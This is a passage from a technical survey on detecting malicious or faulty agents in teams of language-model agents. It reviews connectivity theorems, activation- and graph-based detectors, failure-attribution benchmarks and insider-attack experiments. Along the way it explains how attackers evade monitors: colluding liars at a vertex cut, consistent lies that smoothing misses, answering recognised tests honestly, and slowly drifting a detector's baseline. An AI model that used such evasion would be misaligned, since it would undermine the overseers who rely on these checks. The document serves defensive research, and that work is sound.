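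The remedy is for each agent to project the lists it receives onto φ, because an honest correction can only point along φ. This leaves one number per neighbour, and the agent trims those numbers. If there are at most H attackers, the network is (2H + 1)-robust, and the attackers' policies eventually settle, the honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum of their average reward.

Figura and colleagues assume that nobody can identify the attackers during training. This seems too pessimistic for an attacker that skips the averaging. In a fully connected team with equal weights, all honest agents hold the same average after each round, say (2, −4). An honest message can differ from this average only by a multiple of (1, 0) in situation 0, or of (1, 1) in situation 1. The attacker's message differs by (3, −6), which is a multiple of neither, so the others can identify the attacker at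 once. In effect, this check treats the private reward as an unknown input and ignores it.

An attacker that averages correctly but invents its rewards would pass the check. If it pretends to receive 100 in situation 0 and the step size is 0.05, it adds 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 to the first parameter, which is a direction the check permits. The other agents could detect this only if they knew something about the attacker's rewards, such as an upper limit. A false starting value causes a similar problem, but the attacker can invent a reward at every step.

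### What counts as honest behaviour

An observer with a copy of an agent's reinforcement-learning policy knows the rule the agent should follow, but the rule usually gives only probabilities. Suppose the policy turns left 90% of the time in some situation and right otherwise, while a misbehaving agent turns left only 80% of the time. The observer needs about 80 visits to that situation before the difference reaches three standard errors. A single right turn at the worst possible moment doesn't prove misbehaviour, because an honest agent turns right 10% of the time.

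Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, write a language-model agent's update in the same form as a node's:

x_i(t+1) = Φ_i(x_i(t), neighbours' states)

where Φ_i is the language model. An observer with the same model, instructions, inputs and random numbers could in principle run Φ_i again and compare the results. The rule would then be known exactly, but departing from it would no longer be the same as misbehaving. If someone has trained the model to sabotage the task, it does so by following Φ_i, and the residual is zero. The designer could instead define the rule as the behaviour they intended. Sabotage would then be a departure, but nobody can write down intended behaviour precisely enough to compute a residual from it.

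Honest agents also depart from the intended behaviour. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a number when no agent preferred any particular one. The groups often failed even without a malicious member, and larger groups did worse. A detector that treated every failure to follow the protocol as misbehaviour would flag many honest agents.

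*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers by mistake, since the other agents cannot tell mistakes from manipulation. This is reasonable if the aim is to tolerate bad answers, but it means that ordinary mistakes count towards k even when the aim is to identify attackers.

The survey *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical fault tolerance does not apply to these agents because their outputs are random and their reasoning is opaque. A chi-squared test works despite randomness when the size of the noise is known, but it is difficult to apply here because nobody knows how text from honest agents is distributed.

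### Copies that fail together

In a team of eight fully connected agents, the connectivity is 7, so the honest agents can identify three malicious ones. If each agent fails on 5% of tasks independently of the others, four or more fail together on only about 0.04% of tasks. If all eight are copies of one model and fail on the same tasks, they fail together on 5% of tasks, more than a hundred times as often.

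Measurements suggest that copies are much closer to the second case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so averaging 30 answers was worth only 1.10 independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so by the same formula, averaging answers from 30 different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

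In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. It also warns that buying models from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent, because the companies train on overlapping public data.

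These results undermine the lower threshold of k + 1 for faulty nodes, because copies that make the same mistake do not behave like unrelated random signals. A designer should therefore use 2k + 1 even when no attacker is expected, and set k to at least the number of copies of the most common model. Nine fully connected agents could still satisfy the condition if they comprised three copies each of three models and only one model failed, but not if all nine were copies of the same model. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies similar reasoning by selecting a varied group of models to approve each decision instead of relying on a simple majority.

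The number of misbehaving agents can also grow during operation. The survey of agent security mentions infectious jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an agent misbehave and pass the same input on to other agents.

### Which messages the agents receive

Designers can control messages between software agents much better than radio signals between vehicles. If every agent writes to a log that all the others can read, all agents see the same messages. With private messages, as with the point-to-point links that Pirani and colleagues describe, an agent can send different messages to different recipients. Shared files and tools can also act as communication links that the designer's diagram leaves out.

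A message may also misrepresent what its sender will do. In a physical network, neighbours often measure one another's state directly, but a language-model agent's message is only a statement. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) studies a game in which players announce a move and then choose one, and a malicious player always announces "stag" but plays "hare". If the others can see the moves, they notice the mismatch after one round. If the player contradicts its announcement only half the time, the chance of at least one mismatch in five rounds is 97%. But the announcements are not binding, so a mismatch may also come from an honest player that changed its mind.

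The theorems' guarantees also depend on the network's layout. In the game's star layout, the outer players see only the central player's messages. The central player is therefore a vertex cut of size one, so the theorems provide no guarantee against even a single malicious player.

### Fitting linear models to discussions

If nobody can write down an agent's rule, perhaps an observer can fit one to past discussions. Social scientists have long modelled how people's opinions change, and their simplest model, DeGroot's, is a consensus network:

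x(t+1) = W x(t)

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a pull towards each person's starting opinion:

x(t+1) = S W x(t) + (I − S) x(0)

where the diagonal matrix S says how open each person is to influence. To apply these models to language-model agents, researchers turn each message into a number, or ask the agents to state probabilities, and then fit the weights. The difference between an agent's next opinion and the model's prediction is a residual.

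DeGroot's model fits some language models much more closely than others. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20-round discussions among five copies of the same language model. The residuals from DeGroot's model summed to 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.1025 for Mistral Large. A small sum is not necessarily strong evidence for DeGroot's model, because agents that agree quickly are easy to predict with almost any weights.

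*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for a linear fit. In its experiments, agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds of discussion with one attacker present. A version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, fitted to the rounds up to round 7, explained between 77% and 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10, depending on the language model and task.

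The theory also predicted where an attacker does most harm. According to the formulas, if six agents give their peers' opinions a weight of 0.5, the attacker's share of the final opinion is 58% at the centre of a star, 31% in a fully connected team and 23% at the edge of a star. In the experiments, attackers persuaded honest agents to abandon correct answers in 65%, 33% and 24% of cases, respectively. The predicted and observed percentages measure different things, and 0.5 is only an illustrative value, but the order is the same.

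A model that fits the agents well can still be poor at detecting attackers. On one of the tasks, its predictions of an agent's stated probability are typically off by about 0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Ministral 3 14B. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, a single-step test with a 1% false-alarm rate would miss shifts of up to about 0.16 and 0.45, respectively. More importantly, the attacker also fits the model. The theory describes it as an agent that never moves from its starting opinion, so its residual is near zero. The fitted weights would show that the attacker is stubborn, but they would look the same for an honest agent that is right and refuses to give in.

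Other studies find that agents' discussions drift towards the underlying model's bias. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, placed 20 agents on various networks and gave them averaging weights in their instructions. DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, against or neutral only 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism. But disagreement shrank at close to the predicted rate, halving in about ln 2/(−ln |λ_2|) rounds, where λ_2 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix (6.6 rounds for |λ_2| = 0.9).

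This pattern suggests comparing agents with one another instead of predicting each one's opinion. Suppose every agent in the ring gives weight β to a shared opinion b and the remaining 1 − β to the usual average. The difference w = x_2 − x_4 then follows

w(t+1) = (1 − β) w(t)/3 + u_2(t) − u_4(t)

The shared opinion cancels out, so node 1 can check its neighbours without knowing b. The Fermi estimates support this, since subtracting the group's mean error on each question left teammates' errors with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. The comparison can therefore reveal one agent that behaves differently from the rest, but not a mistake they all share.

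*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence against using these models for detection. The study fitted eight models to discussions among 30 agents. Adding a shared opinion cut the error in the predicted average by up to 88%, while adding a pull towards starting opinions hardly helped. Models that left out the neighbours' influence did remarkably well.

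In Llama 3.1's discussions of climate change, an agent's neighbours together received a weight of only 0.018, while the typical one-step prediction error was about 0.15. Even if an agent had only one neighbour and that neighbour's opinion shifted by 1, half the width of the scale, an observer would need about 650 messages from the agent to see the effect at three standard errors. Identifying distant nodes depends on detecting such effects. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer models may respond more to the conversation, and the neighbour weights for Qwen3 were higher, at 0.05 to 0.17.

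Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that weights are generic. Giving each link its own weight lowered the error on the training data but hardly improved predictions for new discussions, so equal weights described the agents nearly as well. Equal weights were the exceptional case in the ring, and a team of identical agents in symmetrical positions is likely to be close to such a case.

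An observer could also fit a nonlinear rule. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for pairs of agents by estimating how far one agent's opinion moves after a round with an agent that disagrees. The observer would still have to assume that the agents behaved honestly while it collected the data.

### What a vertex cut can hide without linearity

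The limits on identification survive even if every agent follows a nonlinear rule. Let the nodes in a vertex cut S separate the observing side N from the far side F, and let the rules be any functions at all:

x_N(t+1) = f_N(x_N, x_S)

x_S(t+1) = f_S(x_N, x_S, x_F)

x_F(t+1) = f_F(x_S, x_F)

For language-model agents, the states can be whole conversations. Suppose the cut is split into two groups, S1 and S2, with at most k members each, and the far side has two possible histories, a(t) and b(t), which start differently but follow the same rule f_F. Suppose also that S1 always acts as if the far side's history were b, and S2 as if it were a. If the real history is a, only S1 is lying; if it is b, only S2 is. The observing side receives the same messages in both cases, so no algorithm can identify the lying group. If the rules are random, the messages have the same probabilities in both cases,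 and any algorithm that names one group is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

Suppose agent 3 reads a contract, agents 2 and 4 talk to agent 3, and agent 1 hears only from agents 2 and 4. If agent 2 reports that agent 3 found a termination clause and agent 4 reports that agent 3 found none, agent 1 cannot tell who is lying, however intelligent it is.

The liars must be able to imitate the part of the system they hide. In a power grid, this requires a model of the hidden machinery, but if the hidden agents are copies of a public language model, the liars can run another copy. However, software agents can sign their messages cryptographically. If agent 3 signs its findings and agents 2 and 4 must pass them on unaltered, neither can invent a different finding, so the imitation fails. Signatures show who wrote a message but not whether it is true, so agent 3 could still lie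 about the contract.

Part of the positive result also holds, because a majority vote over 2k + 1 separate paths works whatever the messages contain. Honest agents must copy messages exactly, which ordinary software can do for them. The team can therefore establish what each member said, but it still needs a model of a member's rule to work out from later messages whether that member broke it.

### Why probing may help

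A test signal can change which inputs are undetectable in a nonlinear system, but not in a linear one. Suppose an agent outputs h·w, where h is a hidden number and w is the observer's test signal. When w = 0, the output is 0 whatever h is, but when w = 1, the output is h. A language-model agent might likewise show a hidden aim only in response to certain questions.

Several defences already probe the agents. Abedini and colleagues occasionally give the agents questions with known answers and reduce the influence of those that do badly. If an attacker lies on a tenth of all questions and cannot recognise the tests, 50 tests have a 99.5% chance of including at least one lie. Honest mistakes make the lies harder to spot. To distinguish an attacker that is right 70% of the time from an honest agent that is right 80% of the time, the observer needs about 144 tests for the gap between them to equal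 three standard errors.

Hu and colleagues query each neighbour several times with slightly different inputs, discard the most extreme answers and average the rest. This filters out occasional hallucinations and lies, but not a lie that the agent tells consistently. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) first looks for agents whose behaviour has become inconsistent, then questions them individually. Unlike physical machines, software agents can also be asked a question that is then deleted from their context. The researchers did this in the experiments with pairs of agents, so that asking an agent for its opinion could not affect the rest of the discussion.

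None of this restores a guarantee. An agent that recognises a test can answer it honestly and lie the rest of the time.

### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

Learned agents are arguably easier to supervise than generators or vehicles. A designer can log every message, sign it, rerun an agent on the same inputs, question a copy of it or replace its model. Honest agents can also often check an answer for themselves. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), teams solving school mathematics problems still reached correct agreement with up to six malicious agents out of seven, although the classical limit is fewer than a third. The result is consistent with that limit, which applies when honest agents have only one another's messages to rely on, because a mathematics problem gives each agent independent evidence.

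The sceptic's best reply is that all these tools work worst against the misbehaviour that matters most. Sabotage that a model learned in training leaves no residual when an observer reruns that model. Comparing answers from copies of a model doesn't reveal an error they all share, and adding more copies increases confidence in the majority answer without making it more accurate. The optimist's best example also comes from a task with easily checked answers, but people will most want to rely on a team's judgement when they cannot check it themselves.

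The theorems on identifying misbehaving nodes are hard to apply to open-ended work, because they need a definition of misbehaviour that nobody has for such work. Designers can often do without identification. If an honest agent can run a program's tests or look up a quotation, it can reject a bad answer without knowing which agents are malicious. For most teams of language models, an independent way to check the work is therefore likely to be more useful than additional links between the agents.

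## What experiments on teams of learned agents show

Researchers have tried to find misbehaving language-model agents without the assumptions of the previous section, mostly by training a detector on example conversations. None of their experiments directly tests the k + 1 or 2k + 1 threshold. In most of them, a central program reads everything the agents write, so misbehaving agents can't hide anything from it by forming a vertex cut. The main difficulty in these experiments is telling an attack from ordinary behaviour.

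### Detectors that read every message

A graph neural network represents each node of a graph as a list of numbers, which it repeatedly combines with those of the node's neighbours. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a team's conversation. After each round, a text-embedding model turns every agent's messages into numbers. The graph neural network, trained on conversations in which the attackers are labelled, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker. The system cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags.

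The attackers in these tests have malicious instructions, false entries in their memory or tampered tools. Wang and colleagues measure the share of all agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly. The table gives their results for DeepSeek V3 on common-sense questions when the attackers are instructed to mislead the other agents.

| Network | Share at the start | After three rounds | After three rounds with G-Safeguard |
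|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.8% | 55.2% | 31.3% |
| Tree | 24.7% | 63.4% | 28.8% |
| Star | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| Random | 23.8% | 76.3% | 32.2% |

The shape of the network strongly affects how far wrong answers spread, but has little effect once the detector is running. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on larger ones, reducing the final share of wrong answers from 51% to 12% in a team of 65. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack came through their tools, teams with the detector did worse than teams without it on all four networks.

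Labelled attackers are scarce in practice, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector on normal conversations only. They create artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some agents' embeddings, and the detector learns to separate these from the rest. It then gives each agent i in a team of N the score

s_i = −(1/N) Σ_j sim(z_i, z_j)

where z_i is the detector's description of agent i and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two descriptions that point the same way. The agent that least resembles the others gets the highest score.

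This amounts to a majority vote. Suppose a team of eight splits into two camps, with a similarity of 1 within each camp and 0 between them. Three attackers score −3/8 each and five honest agents −5/8, so the attackers look more suspicious. With five attackers and three honest agents, the honest agents look more suspicious instead. An honest agent that is the only one with the right answer would look as suspicious as a lone attacker.

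Exactly three agents were compromised in these tests, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. Miao and colleagues in effect gave the detector the number of compromised agents, k. In a team with one attacker, the same rule would flag at least two honest agents.

They also tested attacks that a detector had not seen in training. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability, here as a percentage, that a detector scores a random attacker above a random honest agent. Guessing gives 50. All the figures are for false memories on common-sense questions, and "unseen" means that G-Safeguard was trained only on malicious instructions.

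| Network | G-Safeguard, familiar attack | G-Safeguard, unseen attack | BlindGuard, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.7 | 59.6 | 73.3 |
| Tree | 93.8 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Star | 96.4 | 64.0 | 75.6 |
| Random | 95.6 | 60.4 | 78.2 |

G-Safeguard is nearly perfect on attacks it was trained on, but little better than guessing on an unfamiliar one. BlindGuard is not trained on particular attacks, so an unfamiliar one hurts its performance less. General-purpose anomaly detectors are no substitute. One of them, DOMINANT, scored between 36 and 40 on the same unfamiliar attack, which is worse than ranking at random.

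### Reading the agents' activations

A misleading message can look entirely ordinary. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, therefore ignore both the messages and the network. Their detector, AcMAS, reads an agent's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally. It takes the list h_i from the model's last layer at the end of a response, scales it to length 1 and compares it with μ, the average of such lists from healthy runs:

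δ_i = 1 − (h_i/‖h_i‖) · μ

It flags agent i if δ_i exceeds a threshold of about 0.12.

Xu and colleagues compromised up to 40% of the agents with attacks that imitate harmless text. The agents either communicated in fixed rounds or worked at their own pace. The table shows results for common-sense questions with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

| Detector | Rounds: attackers flagged | Rounds: honest agents flagged | Own pace: attackers flagged | Own pace: honest agents flagged |
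|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 95% | 4% | 94% | 5% |
| G-Safeguard | 82% | 20% | 55% | 45% |
| BlindGuard | 63% | 30% | 42% | 52% |

The graph-based detectors are designed for rounds, and without them they perform close to chance. Averaged over five test sets without rounds, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed attackers and false alarms, was 0.93 for AcMAS and 0.43 for G-Safeguard. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 for the graph-based methods, which is the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard.) AcMAS's accuracy stayed above 97% in teams of 8 to 80 agents.

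A false-alarm rate of 5% is still high for a large team. If false alarms at different agents are independent, at least one occurs in 34% of rounds with eight honest agents and in 98% of rounds with 80.

A new kind of task causes far more false alarms. When Xu and colleagues calculated the average μ from common-sense questions and then switched the agents to using tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 healthy examples of the new task to the original 100 did not help, though with 300 the false-alarm rate fell to 7%. AcMAS compares every response with the same fixed average, so any unfamiliar input can look like an attack. An observer's residual avoids this problem because it subtracts the response to normal inputs. Recalculating μ from 50 to 100 examples of the new task solves the problem for AcMAS, but somebody has to notice that the task has changed.

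Xu and colleagues leave open the harder problem of attackers who know about the detector. In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS keeps updating μ with the activations of agents it classifies as healthy, so an attacker who stays just below the threshold could gradually shift μ towards malicious behaviour. Xu and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because the attacker would have to avoid detection at every step for a long time.

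### A measurement at the node itself

The connectivity theorems assume that the observing node measures only its own state and those of its neighbours. Reading activations adds a measurement at every agent, so the monitor gets data directly from each suspect and no other agent can block it. In the four-node ring, nodes 2 and 4 could no longer hide the state of node 3. The same would be true of a star or a chain, which is why AcMAS does not need to account for the network's shape.

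The measurement must reach the monitor through a channel that the agents cannot alter, and the monitor needs access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no such access. Xu and colleagues reply that many teams handle private data with open-weight models on their own machines, where the activations are available. Each type of model also needs its own μ, and Xu and colleagues did not test teams that mix types.

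Even with access, a high δ_i shows only that an agent is in an unusual state, which it may have entered after reading a malicious message. Xu and colleagues count such an agent as compromised, which makes sense if the aim is to stop the damage. In the control-theory model, however, an agent that applies its rule to false inputs is behaving correctly, and the misbehaving node is the one that sent them.

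The monitor's output could serve as the trust readings used in linear networks, with 1 for an unflagged agent and 0 for a flagged one. With average readings of 0.95 for honest agents and 0.05 for attackers, 12 independent readings would guarantee an error rate below 1%, while the same guarantee takes about 920 readings in the robot simulations. But repeated readings of one agent on one task are unlikely to be independent.

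Removing an identified agent can also limit how far a team's accuracy recovers. On questions that required five specialised agents, teams without attackers gave the exact answer 62.1% of the time. Under attack, this fell to 4.4%. Removing agents with G-Safeguard raised it only to 35.5%, because the removed agents' work was missing. AcMAS instead shifts a flagged agent's activations towards μ and has it answer again, which raised accuracy to 61.9%.

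### Finding the agent behind an honest failure

Teams also fail when nobody attacks them. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains logs of such failures, and the task is to identify which agent was responsible and at which step. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it has 184 logs, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Human experts marked the earliest error in each log whose correction would have made the run succeed. A fault in this sense differs from a rule violation, since an agent can break its instructions harmlessly or cause a failure while following them.

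Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, EMFA, works out which steps used information from which others and traces the failure backwards. A language model then considers up to four candidate errors and judges which correction would have made the run succeed. CHIEF is the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*.

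| Method | Right agent, hand-built | Right agent, generated | Right step, hand-built | Right step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| One prompt with the whole log | 48.3% | 59.5% | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 50.0% |

In the 58 logs from the hand-built system, EMFA found the right agent in only one more log than CHIEF did. The teams are also small. *POIROT* (2026), which has agents audit one another, uses 121 of the generated cases, and 112 of these have only two or three agents. Picking an agent at random would be right in about 36% of these 121 cases, so 66.7% is less than twice as good as chance. EMFA's scores come from GPT-4o, an old model, but three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

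Experts can also disagree about which agent caused a failure, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers 289 expert-labelled cases that allow more than one answer. Who&When Pro avoids this disagreement by creating the failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 runs from 15 agent frameworks, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on Who&When Pro's 1,750 text-only multi-agent runs, because methods already solve nearly all the single-agent ones.

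Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that high scores on inserted errors can be misleading. In 310 of 311 runs from one system in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error. Models trained on these runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When they added reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by about 4.

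A similar problem appears in AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors. A simple classifier given only the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The scores for G-Safeguard and AcMAS also come from staged attacks, so they may partly reflect how the attacks were staged.

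The Aegis benchmark comes closest to the task in the identification theorem, because several agents may be at fault and a judge must find them all. It contains over 9,000 runs from six systems, according to *ASCon* (2026). Xu and Gao report that GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of 600 test runs, while blaming every agent was right in 1.5% of those runs. Under a score that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 got 50.0% and blaming every agent got 49.2%.

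### Reaching agreement with an insider present

Some experiments have no detector and measure only how much harm a malicious member does. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three honest GPT-4o agents to gather at one of 21 positions on a line within ten rounds. They succeeded in 95% of 500 runs when a fourth agent was also honest, 86% when it was an insider instructed to prevent agreement, and 83% when it was an insider trained to do so. The difference between the last two rates is small enough to be due to chance.

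Failure to agree is therefore weak evidence of an insider. Suppose one team in ten has a trained insider. Since 17% of those teams and 5% of the others fail to agree, a team that fails to agree has a 27% chance of containing an insider. The failure also doesn't indicate which agent is the insider.

Agents can often limit the harm without identifying which agent is misbehaving. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to F of those that score below its own answer, and then revises its answer. The tests used seven agents: four strong, two honest but weak, and one malicious. F was set to 3 to cover the weak and malicious agents. On commonsense questions in a fully connected team, the strong agents' accuracy went from 83% to 82%. With an earlier method that relied on each agent's stated confidence, it fell from 85% to 17%,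 because the malicious agent always claimed to be certain.

Hu and colleagues, whose agents answer the same question several times with slightly altered inputs, prove that this keeps an agent's most likely decision unchanged if hallucinations and lies shift its inputs by less than

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random alterations, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely decisions, and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the guarantee does not cover a bigger lie.

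### How the results compare with the thresholds

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) come closest to testing a classical limit. They asked 15 honest agents, running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, to agree on an integer between 0 and 50, and added increasing numbers of malicious agents. With 15 honest agents in a fully connected team, Dolev's limit is seven malicious ones. But with six, the honest agents never agreed in ten attempts, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Even without malicious agents, they failed in 10% to 40% of attempts.

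The agents agreed almost every time when a program removed the most extreme numbers before showing them the rest, even with more than seven malicious agents. This is consistent with the limit, which concerns the worst possible attacker. The attackers here didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the scale. A cleverer attacker could choose numbers within the honest range.

The table compares three experiments with the connectivity that the theorem requires for identifying the misbehaving agents.

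| Experiment | Misbehaving agents | Connectivity required | Actual connectivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, chain, tree and star | 3 | 7 | 1 | AUC of 75 to 86 for BlindGuard and over 99 for G-Safeguard against malicious instructions on common-sense questions |
| *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, seven fully connected agents | 3 | 7 | 6 | Strong agents kept nearly all their accuracy on commonsense questions |
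| Anand and Pappas, 21 fully connected agents | 6 | 13 | 20 | Honest agents never agreed without a filter |

These results don't contradict the theorem, even though the teams below the threshold did well and the team above it failed. The theorem applies to an observer that sees only its neighbours, but Miao and colleagues' detector reads every message. In the second experiment, the agents could judge the answers for themselves. In the third, a suitable algorithm existed, but the agents weren't running it.

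Most studies that vary the network don't vary its connectivity. Wang and colleagues contrast the chain and tree, which they describe as low-connectivity networks, with high-connectivity ones, but an ordinary star also has a vertex connectivity of 1. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* places an adversary at the centre or edge of a four-agent star, with 20 trials of each, but tests its ring without one. Anand and Pappas also used a sparser network in which agents that discard extreme values are guaranteed to reach agreement despite up to four malicious members. Even when agents did not discard extreme values, agreement was common with up to four malicious members and declined with more. The limit of four comes from a condition similar to robustness and applies to agreement rather than identification.

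In a direct test, each agent would see only its neighbours' messages. To make misbehaviour unambiguous, each agent could hold a fact and pass on the others' facts word for word. If eight agents were linked like the cube network described earlier, every honest agent should be able to identify one malicious agent, but not always two that collude. Researchers could then add links until the connectivity reached 5 and check whether the honest agents could identify both.
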